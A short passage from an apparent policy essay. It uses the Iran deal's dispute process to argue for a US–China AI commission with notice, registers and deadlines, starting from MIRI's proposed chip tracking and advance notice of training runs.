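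Most of the disputes over the Iran deal involved governments that were still undecided, although the sceptics are right about states that have already made up their minds. Iran reduced its compliance in steps that it offered to reverse, and the E3 spent more than five years deciding whether to use their penalty. Clear deadlines and an enforced pause could have affected those choices, even though they would not have kept the United States in the deal. Notice also has some value when a state leaves anyway, because it gives the others time to prepare.

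A harder objection is that the United States and China may not want mutual limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* questions whether their dialogue should be treated like an arms control negotiation. If it should not be, a commission would have no breaches to punish and would need only the rules on meetings by request, a register, named officials on each side and a deadline for answering questions.

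MIRI's plan also begins with measures that need no penalty. The two governments would first track their own chips, then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after that. A commission could practise its five-day replies on those notices, when a late or evasive answer would do far less harm than in a dispute over a banned run.
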